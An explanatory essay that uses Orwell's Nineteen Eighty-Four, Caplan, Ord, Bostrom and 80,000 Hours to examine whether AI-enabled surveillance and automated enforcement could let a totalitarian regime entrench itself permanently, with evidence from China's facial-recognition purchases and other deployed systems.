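# Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four and whether AI could make totalitarian rule permanent

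## How the Party in Nineteen Eighty-Four plans to rule for ever

George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is a novel about a dictatorship whose rulers aim to make their overthrow impossible. Orwell (1903–1950), an English journalist, novelist and democratic socialist, wrote it with Stalin's Soviet Union and Hitler's Germany in mind. Political scientists call such regimes totalitarian, meaning that they seek to remake people's whole lives and beliefs. The historian Richard Pipes listed the features of totalitarianism as an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, party command of the army and all means of communication, and central direction of the economy. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and Soviet rule a little over seventy. Orwell imagined a version that would not end, which is why writers on the long-term future keep returning to his novel. Several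 of them now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could supply the means of permanent rule that earlier dictators lacked.

The story takes place in London in about 1984. Britain has become Airstrip One, a province of Oceania, one of the world's three super-states. Big Brother, a moustached face on posters whom nobody has ever seen in person, is at the top. Below him, the Inner Party, six million people or slightly under 2% of the population, makes the decisions, and the Outer Party carries them out. The rest, about 85%, are the proles, who do the heavy work. Winston Smith belongs to the Outer Party and rewrites old newspapers at the Ministry of Truth so that they agree with whatever the Party now claims. He starts a secret diary, begins an affair with a colleague, Julia, and confides in O'Brien, an Inner Party official whom he wrongly takes for a fellow rebel. The Thought Police, who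 hunt people with disloyal opinions, arrest the couple, and O'Brien tortures Winston until he loves Big Brother.

### Whom the telescreen watches

The telescreen is a metal plaque like a dull mirror, set into the wall of Winston's flat. It broadcasts propaganda and transmits sound and pictures back to the police. Winston can turn it down but cannot switch it off. It picks up anything louder than a very low whisper, and anything he does within its field of view. The Thought Police can connect to any flat whenever they like, but Winston cannot tell when they are watching and can only guess how often they do so, or on what system. So he behaves as if they were always watching, and the habit has long since become instinct. This saves the police a good deal of work, because a person who might be under observation at any moment will mostly police himself. But Winston dares to begin the diary partly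 because the unusual layout of his living room leaves one alcove out of the telescreen's view.

Most of Oceania's inhabitants do not live like this. Orwell limits the constant watch to "every citizen important enough to be worth watching", and the great majority of proles have no telescreen at home. Instead, a few police agents move among them, spreading false rumours and eliminating anyone who looks capable of becoming dangerous. Christopher Snowdon, in *An introduction to Nineteen Eighty-Four*, written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, points out that the Party leaves 85% of the people almost unmonitored. He is answering critics who object that no government could spy so closely on so many people, since half the population would have to watch the other half. Human watchers can follow only so many people, so the Party concentrates them on the 15%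 or so who might organise something.

### Four ways to fall

Winston learns how the regime works from a forbidden treatise, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*. Its supposed author is Emmanuel Goldstein, an early leader of the Party who turned against it. The book divides every society in history into the High, the Middle and the Low. The High want to stay where they are, and the Middle want to change places with them. Every so often the Middle win over the Low with talk of liberty and justice, overthrow the High with their help, and then push the Low back into servitude. The Party's founders understood this cycle and meant to end it once they had become the High themselves.

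To rule for ever, the Party had to know how rulers lose power. Goldstein says there are only four ways: a foreign enemy conquers them, they govern so inefficiently that the masses revolt, they allow a strong and discontented middle group to form, or they lose their self-confidence and willingness to govern. Usually all four are present to some degree. He concludes that a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently.

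The Party relies on geography and stalemate to prevent conquest. Two oceans protect Oceania, vast land spaces protect Eurasia, and a large, industrious population protects Eastasia. All three states have atomic bombs. Hundreds fell on industrial centres in the 1950s, and the rulers stopped when they saw that a few more would destroy organised society and their own power with it. The three states now fight a permanent, limited war around the Equator and the Pole. No side can win, and the war props up all three regimes "like three sheaves of corn".

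Goldstein stresses that the stalemate also frees rulers from having to respect facts. In earlier centuries, the risk of defeat forced them to. In politics two and two might make five, but anyone designing a gun had to make them four, and stronger neighbours sooner or later conquered inefficient nations. That pressure disappears once nobody can lose a war. "Nothing is efficient in Oceania except the Thought Police," he writes, and the Party can survive that inefficiency. He adds that a truly permanent peace between sealed-off states would serve the Party just as well.

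Revolt from below hardly worries the Party. Goldstein argues that the masses never rise merely because they are oppressed, and that without a standard of comparison they do not even become aware of the oppression. The Party therefore keeps its subjects away from foreigners, and clerks like Winston alter the records so that life always seems to have improved. Machines could have made everyone comfortable, but people with leisure would become literate, learn to think for themselves, and eventually notice that the privileged minority had no function. So the Party uses the war to keep factories making weapons, which use up labour without feeding or housing anybody. The one danger Goldstein sees from the proles is that advances in industry could make it necessary to educate them, but military and commercial rivalry are no longer important, so the schools are getting worse.

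This is the weakest part of the scheme as social science. Snowdon points out that near-universal literacy has not produced a matching desire for revolution, and that a party with this much control could keep new wealth from the proles without needing a war to destroy it.

Goldstein thinks the Party should fear a new group just beneath it, made up of "able, under-employed, power-hungry people". The Party promotes or removes such people. Candidates enter the Inner or Outer Party by examination at sixteen. The Party keeps weak candidates out of the Inner Party and makes ambitious Outer Party members harmless by promoting them. Proles in practice cannot join, and the Thought Police kill the most gifted of them. Orwell had met a gentler form of this idea in the work of James Burnham, an American political writer whose *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) also suggested the three super-states to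 him. Burnham, following the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, held that a ruling class survives by constantly admitting able recruits from below, so that no class of malcontents can form. He thought this was most likely where democratic habits survived and opposition was legal, whereas Orwell's Party does it without either.

The remaining danger to the Party lies in its rulers' own minds. Goldstein writes that "ultimately the determining factor is the mental attitude of the ruling class itself." He says past oligarchies either grew stupid and arrogant and failed to adjust to changing circumstances, or grew liberal and made concessions when they should have used force. The Party protects itself against both with doublethink, the ability to keep "two contradictory beliefs in one's mind simultaneously" and sincerely hold each of them. An official who falsifies a statistic has to know what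 he is doing, or he would do it carelessly, but he also has to believe the false figure, or he would feel like a liar and begin to doubt. Members learn doublethink through mental training that starts in childhood, and it lets the Party believe itself infallible while still learning from its mistakes. Goldstein thinks it may prevent historical change for thousands of years.

The Party also does not pass power down through families. Goldstein observes that hereditary aristocracies have never lasted long, whereas organisations that adopt their members, such as the Catholic Church, have sometimes lasted for many centuries. A group goes on ruling "so long as it can nominate its successors", no matter whose children they are. The leader's death is not a danger either, since Big Brother is only the face the Party shows to the world, and Goldstein feels reasonably sure that he will never die.

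The Party's plan depends almost entirely on doublethink, and there is little evidence that a whole ruling class could keep it up. Orwell did have a model in the British communists. As Snowdon recounts, they denounced the Nazis until the Hitler-Stalin pact of 1939, fell silent or worse for twenty months, and turned fiercely anti-Nazi again when Germany invaded Russia. But they were a small party, and the episode lasted less than two years. Oceania's rulers would have to do the same in every generation without a serious lapse.

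### O'Brien's boot

Winston stops reading Goldstein's book just before it explains why the Party wants to rule for ever. O'Brien later tells him the reason while torturing him in the Ministry of Love. The Party seeks power for its own sake: "The object of power is power." O'Brien describes the future as a boot stamping on a human face, for ever. Winston protests that a civilisation founded on hatred could not endure, but O'Brien dismisses the objection.

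O'Brien's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever is a torturer's boast to Winston, a prisoner whose last hope he is trying to break. Later writers often quote it on its own, as though it were Orwell's forecast. Snowdon quotes the critic Dorian Lynskey, who sees O'Brien less as a man than as a thought experiment about the worst that could happen.

O'Brien also claims to have helped write Goldstein's treatise, so the only full account of how the Party will last may come from the Party itself. Some critics conclude that the treatise is another police fabrication. Snowdon disagrees, arguing that Orwell would hardly have interrupted a novel with long stretches of political theory unless he had something to say in them. Snowdon adds that Orwell had described the Soviet regime as oligarchical collectivism as early as 1940, and that O'Brien himself confirms the account is true. Snowdon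 seems right about how Oceania works, but the reader has only O'Brien's word that the Party will last for ever.

### How far Orwell believed it

Orwell's view of the question shifted over the ten years before the novel came out. In a 1939 passage that Snowdon reprints, he noted that every past tyranny had met resistance or fallen because human nature desired liberty, but he doubted whether human nature was constant. He thought a modern state might produce "a breed of men who do not wish for liberty", much as farmers had produced hornless cows. The Inquisition had failed at this, but it lacked a modern state's resources.

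Seven years later Orwell argued the opposite in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), which attacks Burnham's habit of treating whoever was winning as invincible. Burnham had predicted a German victory when Germany was advancing, and Soviet domination of Eurasia when the Soviet army was advancing. Orwell replied that Germany lost largely because of the structure Burnham admired. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union while Britain was still undefeated and America was plainly preparing to fight, and Orwell argued that rulers are most likely to make mistakes of that size in countries where public opinion has no power. He predicted that the Soviet regime would either democratise or perish, and that the everlasting slave empire Burnham imagined would never arise, or would not endure if it did, because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society".

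He gave little support for that last claim, but the argument about mistakes is serious, and Oceania is set up so that it doesn't apply. A dictatorship that blunders falls when it has an enemy strong enough to punish the blunder. In the novel no super-state can conquer another, so the Party can be as foolish as it likes about everything except its own security. In 1947, in *Toward European Unity*, another essay that Snowdon quotes, Orwell had already called a world of two or three unconquerable super-states the worst of the likely futures, because each would also be "unable to be overthrown by any internal rebellion".

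When Orwell described the finished novel, he claimed less than O'Brien does. In a statement of June 1949 he called it a parody, wrote that "something like NINETEEN EIGHTY-FOUR could happen", and gave the moral as "Don't let it happen. It depends on you." People usually take this to mean that the book is a warning and not a forecast. Snowdon prefers to call it a conditional prophecy, because Orwell added that the world was moving in this direction. The economist Bryan Caplan, who annotated Goldstein's treatise for a book club on his blog Bet On It, guesses that Orwell probably did not accept all of its general claims.

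Some readers see the novel's appendix as a hint that the Party eventually falls. It describes Newspeak, the reduced form of English with which the Party hopes to make disloyal thoughts impossible to express. Orwell wrote it in ordinary English and in the past tense, as a scholar might describe a dead language, and a footnote in the first chapter similarly reads, "Newspeak was the official language of Oceania." These readers argue that nobody could write about Newspeak this way while the Party ruled. Their reading is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because the whole novel is in the past tense and Orwell never reveals who is supposed to have written the appendix or when.

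A difference between printings is equally weak evidence for the same conclusion. At the end of the first edition, the broken Winston writes "2+2=5" in the dust on a café table. Snowdon reports that the 5 is missing from a March 1950 impression and from British copies until 1987. Orwell may have asked for the change before he died in January 1950, or a printer may have dropped a piece of type.

Snowdon's main criticism is that Orwell overestimated how likely Oceania was. Orwell thought capitalism was obviously doomed, which left only democratic socialism or totalitarianism, and he had growing doubts about democratic socialism. He was too pessimistic about liberalism. Capitalist democracies survived, British wages quadrupled in real terms between 1950 and 2000, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Snowdon blames Orwell's lack of interest in economics, while Kenneth McIntyre (2010), in *Orwell's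 Despair*, blames his political philosophy. McIntyre argues that Orwell saw the state as an enterprise that the government manages for a common purpose, and neglected the alternative of a state that only maintains the laws under which people pursue their own purposes.

Both critics write from the free-market side, but history since 1949 supports them on how likely Britain was to turn into Airstrip One. They offer less on whether such a state, once in place, would fall. Snowdon argues that central planning creates shortages and that shortages stir up unrest, but he grants that planning also gives the rulers enough power to hold the unrest down through extreme repression. In Goldstein's account, the Party even regards the shortages as an advantage, because when everything is scarce, a small privilege is enough to set its owner apart from the people below.

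## Caplan and Ord on a regime that never ends

Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat" asks whether such a state would fall. It is a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. Caplan quotes the four ways Goldstein says a ruling group can fall, and asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived. If something in totalitarianism wears it out, he reasons, it hardly belongs in a book about global catastrophes. If the regimes fell through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, later rulers could learn from them and hold on indefinitely. He admits that there are few cases to go on, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc's communist governments as a single observation because their falls were so closely connected.

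### How three regimes ended

Nazi Germany fell because foreign armies crushed it. Caplan sees no serious opposition to Hitler at home, and he notes that the generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than Hitler did. He thinks Hitler would have stayed dictator for life if he had been more cautious abroad. This account leaves out the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, though Germany was already losing the war by then. A bigger problem is that Caplan himself explains why such regimes make disastrous decisions. The fate of millions depends on one man's quirks, and subordinates keep quiet about trouble ahead because warnings sound disloyal. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of the coming German invasion, and Hitler declared war on the United States. Orwell had argued against Burnham that the system itself produces such blunders. If he was right, the system helped cause Germany's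 defeat.

Stalin and Mao were far less expansionist, and both ruled until they died. Milder successors then ended totalitarian rule in their countries. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let many of Stalin's victims back into the Party. The Party now admitted that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised believers at home and abroad. The colleagues who later removed Khrushchev silenced discussion of the Party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder. As they aged, they found it harder to pick a reliable veteran of the Stalin years as leader, and in 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms escalated, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had broken up.

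China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands and began moving towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan classes it as authoritarian from then on, because the government let people lead relatively normal lives.

Caplan rejects the common view that these systems changed because they did not work. Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In his account, the new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for totalitarian policies. A more determined party could have prevented the reforms. The Politburo, the Soviet Party's ruling committee, could have considered only hardliners for leader in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

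### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan argues in the chapter that successors softened probably mainly because there were free countries where people were visibly richer and happier. Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but the news leaked in, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves. Many of these officials lost faith in their own system.

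A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, and Caplan thinks this probably lets it last a few more generations. But a closed country cannot adopt ideas from abroad, so it stagnates while its neighbours grow, until they can remove its rulers at little risk. In what he calls the totalitarian dilemma, a regime needs committed successors to last, but to keep up with free rivals it has to expose them to influences that weaken their commitment. Authoritarian governments face this problem much less, since many of them offer a tolerable life and their officials have less to be disillusioned about.

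The dilemma disappears if there are no free countries left. A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation would help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid the changes that threaten us". Orwell's three super-states would come close to the same result, since all three are equally miserable. Caplan sees secession as the danger to the rulers in that case, because each additional country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

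He therefore names two dangers: technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government. He does not count the telescreen as an important example of the first. Better surveillance would catch more dissidents, but the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand a year. The real threat to the regime came from party members who hid their doubts, and Caplan thinks cameras would do little to expose them. He worries more about brain scans that could, drugs that make people docile, and genetic screening or engineering for obedience. Medicine that kept a dictator healthy for ever would also solve the succession problem, and he writes that with it Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power. Later writers add AI systems that carry on a dead ruler's policies.

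World government looked remote in 2008, but Caplan thought it could emerge over a few centuries. The European Union had moved perhaps halfway to regional government without conquest, other regions might copy it, and the unions might eventually merge. Fear of shared dangers such as climate change could speed this up. Caplan expected a world government to begin democratically if it began at all, but he saw some risk that it would then turn totalitarian, with no free countries outside it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, had suggested in a 2006 article that one country might instead use a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI to subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could rearrange world politics. If he is wrong, a regime could skip the slow, peaceful route that most of his chapter describes.

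### Caplan's odds

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He concedes that this involves guesswork, but thinks that explicit numbers make disagreements clearer and force people to revise their views when evidence comes in. His estimate rises to 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1% if the number does not fall at all. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality traits, his estimate is 3% if parents remain free to use it as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

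Caplan puts the risk at 25% under a single world state and at only 5% overall, so he must think the chance of a single world state is at most one in five. His 0.1% figure is harder to understand, because a world government could hardly arise while the number of independent countries stayed the same. Perhaps he was allowing for countries that are independent only in name.

### What Caplan accepts and rejects in Goldstein

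Caplan returned to the subject in January 2021, in notes on Goldstein's treatise that he also published on the economics site Econlib. Goldstein claims that the Party faces only two real dangers, a new group of able, discontented people and growing doubt in its own ranks, and Caplan calls this claim "brilliant". He agrees that the masses hardly ever overthrow anyone, and says Haiti's was apparently the only slave revolt with lasting success. He thinks Oceania would be even more stable than Orwell made it. The Party fears that educated proles would start to question the social order, but Caplan doubts that people trained for technical work often apply what they learn to politics.

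His main objection is that the Inner Party has no power struggles. If Oceania existed, he writes, power struggles alone would create enough instability to change the regime. He also doubts that a state covering several continents could have no ethnic rivalries for ambitious politicians to exploit, given that the Soviet Union broke up along national lines after seventy years of propaganda about a common Soviet identity.

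In the same notes, Caplan makes his boldest historical claim, that the Soviet Union would still exist if Gorbachev had been "a self-confident Stalinist". He was more cautious in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, when a reader asked whether reform would have come without Gorbachev. He answered that it would have come eventually, but could have taken decades. The Party had already passed Gorbachev over for older men, and if they had lived a few years longer, a youngish hardliner could easily have got the job. This is a plausible argument that the Soviet Union could have lasted longer, but it gives no reason to think the regime could have lasted for ever.

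Caplan's explanation of why successors soften had also changed. In his reply to the reader, he called knowledge of the West a minor factor in the rulers' loss of confidence, compared with Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin and the return of former prisoners to the Party. In his first set of notes, on Bet On It, he argued more generally that ambitious pragmatists outnumber ruthless fanatics by at least ten to one in every population and are good at faking fanaticism to get ahead. He added in Part 6 of the commentary that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to the top, while settled regimes attract cautious and slightly squeamish careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. He therefore predicted that the leaders of China and Iran would become markedly more moderate over the following forty years.

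The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, but if the mechanism is real, it undermines part of the 2008 argument. Careerists would rise in a world state just as they do in a single country. World government would still protect the regime from foreign armies and embarrassing comparisons with free neighbours, but its leaders would probably soften anyway. To prevent that, the regime would need a reliable way to tell believers from careerists, which makes technology a more important danger than world government.

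Caplan writes in these notes, "Facial recognition plus ubiquitous cameras plus AI approximates constant surveillance." He thinks the potential for totalitarian oppression has probably reached a new height, although Xi Jinping's China remains far freer than Mao's. He does not retract his earlier view that closer surveillance would do little to make a regime last.

### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

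Caplan's government only has to last a thousand years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers a worse case, in which humanity never recovers. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future in which humanity is stuck: a world without people (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

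He then divides the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, gives an example of each kind. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined one in which everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have, although it is nearly worthless. Bostrom's example is a dazzling technological society whose members have handed everything over to machines that feel nothing, so nobody is left to enjoy it.

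In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the others. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual model, since the Inner Party wants Oceania to stay as it is and forces everyone else to live in it. An earlier version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord at length on this type. Ord regards Hitler and Stalin as proof that a ruler can build a superpower while keeping extreme control over its people. He is unsure whether either wanted to rule the whole world or had the means to create a lasting regime. AI could supply some of those means by automatically monitoring everything people do in public, both on the street and online. Encrypted messages help rebels, but Ord sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control.

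Ord counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, however cruel it is. It need not be inescapable or last for millions of years, but when it ends, humanity must be much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. A dystopia that lasted until some outside force destroyed humanity would qualify. Ord would call one that ended with humanity's chances intact a dark age. By this test, Caplan's thousand-year government might be only a dark age, whereas the rule O'Brien describes, if it really lasted for ever, would be an existential catastrophe even with billions of people still alive. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction.

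### The 80,000 Hours estimate

Stephen Clare rewrote the 80,000 Hours guide in 2024 and tried to estimate the risk. For totalitarianism to ruin the future, he writes, such a regime has to emerge, come to dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. In the past, three forces brought these regimes down: competition from other states, resistance at home and the succession problem. Clare thinks that advanced AI could help a dictator against all three. He then multiplies three guesses, covering roughly the next century:

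- 25% that future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible
- 25% that a leader or group tries to use it for this
- 5% that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The product is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320. Clare rounds this to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Entrenchment possible: 75% instead of 25% | 0.94% |
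| Somebody tries: 100% instead of 25% | 1.25% |
| Attempt succeeds: 1% instead of 5% | 0.06% |
| Attempt succeeds: 20% instead of 5% | 1.25% |
| Attempt succeeds: 50% instead of 5% | 3.1% |

Clare's estimate would be only 5% even if entrenchment were certainly possible and somebody certainly tried it, because he gives an attempt a 5% chance of success. That chance therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest to judge, because nobody has yet tried this with advanced AI. Clare sets it low because a dictator trying to rule forever would face technical problems, fierce resistance and many unforeseen changes. His 25% chance that somebody would try looks too low. About half the world's countries are autocracies by the count of V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, and nearly all their rulers have wanted to stay in power. Clare himself recounts that Kim Il-Sung, the founder of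 North Korea, spent public money on longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans.

The guide originally put the risk at about 1 in 30,000, by multiplying factors of 10%, 3% and 1%. After feedback, 80,000 Hours raised the figure roughly a hundredfold, which shows how little evidence there is for the factors. David Althaus, who has written on the dangers of malevolent leaders, thought the original figure left out much of the problem. Clare expected other countries to unite against a rising totalitarian power, but Althaus points out that dictatorships often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He also thinks a regime could do enormous harm even if it controlled only part of the future. He puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a substantial share of the future at perhaps more than 1%.

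Caplan's 5% and Clare's 0.3% are closer than they look, because Caplan's figure covers ten centuries and Clare's covers only one. If Clare's risk stayed at 0.31% in every century, it would add up to about 3% over a thousand years. The two men are also estimating different events. Caplan counts only a regime that rules the whole world, though it may fall after a thousand years. Clare includes regimes that hold just one large country, provided they last indefinitely. The earlier version of the guide described Caplan's 5% as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", which blurred this difference.

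### Surveillance as protection

Caplan fears that people will build a world government to save themselves from some other catastrophe. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why they might have to. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

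Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

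Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, general protection requires both extremely effective policing and strong global governance, although one alone would be enough against some dangers. He imagines policing through a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and alerts human officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It would watch everybody, whereas Orwell's Party watches only those who might organise something.

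80,000 Hours considers it a mistake to read this as a plea for a global surveillance state, as many readers do. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says he is giving one reason for surveillance and global governance, not a final verdict. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government it might be "game over for political progress". But he doubts that the world can wait for a black ball to appear before acting, because the Panopticon would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread in days. He therefore considers building the system early and keeping it mostly unused, with its operation requiring approval from several independent bodies. He admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

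Caplan thinks that people who see the world this way underestimate the dangers of the remedy. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that some grave evil, such as private property or the supposed decline of the Aryan race, justified great sacrifices. He imagines exaggerated fears of doom leading to a world government that then turns totalitarian. He would leave new technologies in private hands, scrutinise governments closely and keep many countries competing. Still, he grants that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

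In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, adds another objection to the surveillance plan. He argues that totalitarian rule itself produces people who want to destroy civilisation, so reducing it also protects civilisation. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional character is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the concern is reasonable because Bostrom's plan depends on catching every such person.

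Caplan puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism at 25% under a single world government and at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall. If a thousand years of totalitarianism were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Bostrom gives no probability for his hypothesis, so he does not claim a reduction of that size. For now he suggests narrower steps that would not require a world government or make people wear cameras, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

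## The case that AI removes the old weaknesses

Caplan doubted that better cameras would do much to prolong a dictatorship. Writers who think AI could do more argue that rulers have needed people for more than surveillance. They also needed people to make arrests, give advice and eventually succeed them, and those people could be squeamish or disloyal, and would eventually die. If machines did the work, a ruler would no longer depend on these people. The argument is strongest for surveillance, where the evidence includes prices and systems already in use. It becomes more speculative when applied to soldiers, successors and foreign rivals.

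### The price of a watcher

East Germany shows how many people it takes to watch a country without automation. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the German agency that kept the Stasi's files. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, revised from an earlier estimate of 174,000, and puts the population at 16 million. That is one employee or informer for every 57 people, or one full-time employee for every 176.

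A cheap AI model could read far more text for much less money. Suppose each of those 16 million people writes 5,000 words of messages a day, which is a high estimate. That is about 6,700 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text, or 2.4 million tokens a year. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 nano, its smallest GPT-5 model, at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Reading one person's messages for a year would cost about 12 cents, and writing a 50-token verdict on them every day would add less than a cent. Covering the whole country would cost about $2 million a year, or $23 for each full-time Stasi employee.

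This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, transcribing speech and following up whatever the model flags, and a small model would raise many false alarms. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be about $13 a person, less than a tenth of what Bostrom estimated for his wearable cameras. At these prices, Orwell's Party could also monitor the proles, most of whom have no telescreen in the novel.

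In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman imagine a separate AI system watching each person around the clock. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight powerful AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that rate, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same watcher might cost between about $300 and $15,000 a year.

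A shortage of watchers cannot have been East Germany's main problem, though. Its government lost power in 1989 with the Stasi still in place, while Stalin, at the height of his terror, had kept power with about one secret police officer for every 5,800 people.

### Whether the watching works

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep order comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest there leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether unrest then falls. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They compared each prefecture, a district below the province, with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes.

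Police and other security agencies bought more AI software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so the economists also estimated the effect using only the unrest that came from local weather. That effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer police, and a larger share of the recruits were in desk jobs.

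It was harder to test whether the technology worked, because the places that buy the most of it are the ones that expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, checking whether conditions that make protest more likely had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not just from a richer or better-run local government.

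The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and dampening weather-dependent protests does not make rule permanent. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their other main result may matter more in the long run. Firms that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary customers. In Caplan's dilemma, a closed regime stagnates and its free neighbours overtake it. A regime whose repression funds advanced technology has less reason to fear that.

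Several kinds of government already use such systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces the history of six. Sfera lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces, and by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many former protesters say police arrested them ahead of big public holidays, before any new protest had begun. In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority. Its cameras are advanced, but it uses simple rules to select people for detention. A language model could replace those rules with something closer to an officer's judgement.

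Police or soldiers in democracies use three of the other four systems. Flock Safety, a private company, has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, own the recordings, which police can search. Thirteen British police forces use vans with live facial recognition. In Gaza, the Israeli army's Lavender system recommended people as military targets with an error margin of 10%. The army says that analysts verified each target against international law, but reporters found that some analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that the target was male. Israel may have since stopped using Lavender. The sixth system, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam, is the only one known to have been scrapped. Its owners dropped it after audits found bias.

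Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can support authoritarian practices under any type of government, even if it is not very capable. They looked for features that help repression and left those that restrain it for later work, so their study cannot show how well democratic safeguards work. The Amsterdam case does suggest one way democracies may differ, since outsiders could test the system there and the city acted on what they found.

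### Soldiers who cannot refuse

A regime that has identified its opponents still needs people to arrest them. The Soviet hardliners' coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that every dictator depends on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon him. If his army and police were made up of completely loyal drones and robots, he would no longer need most of them.

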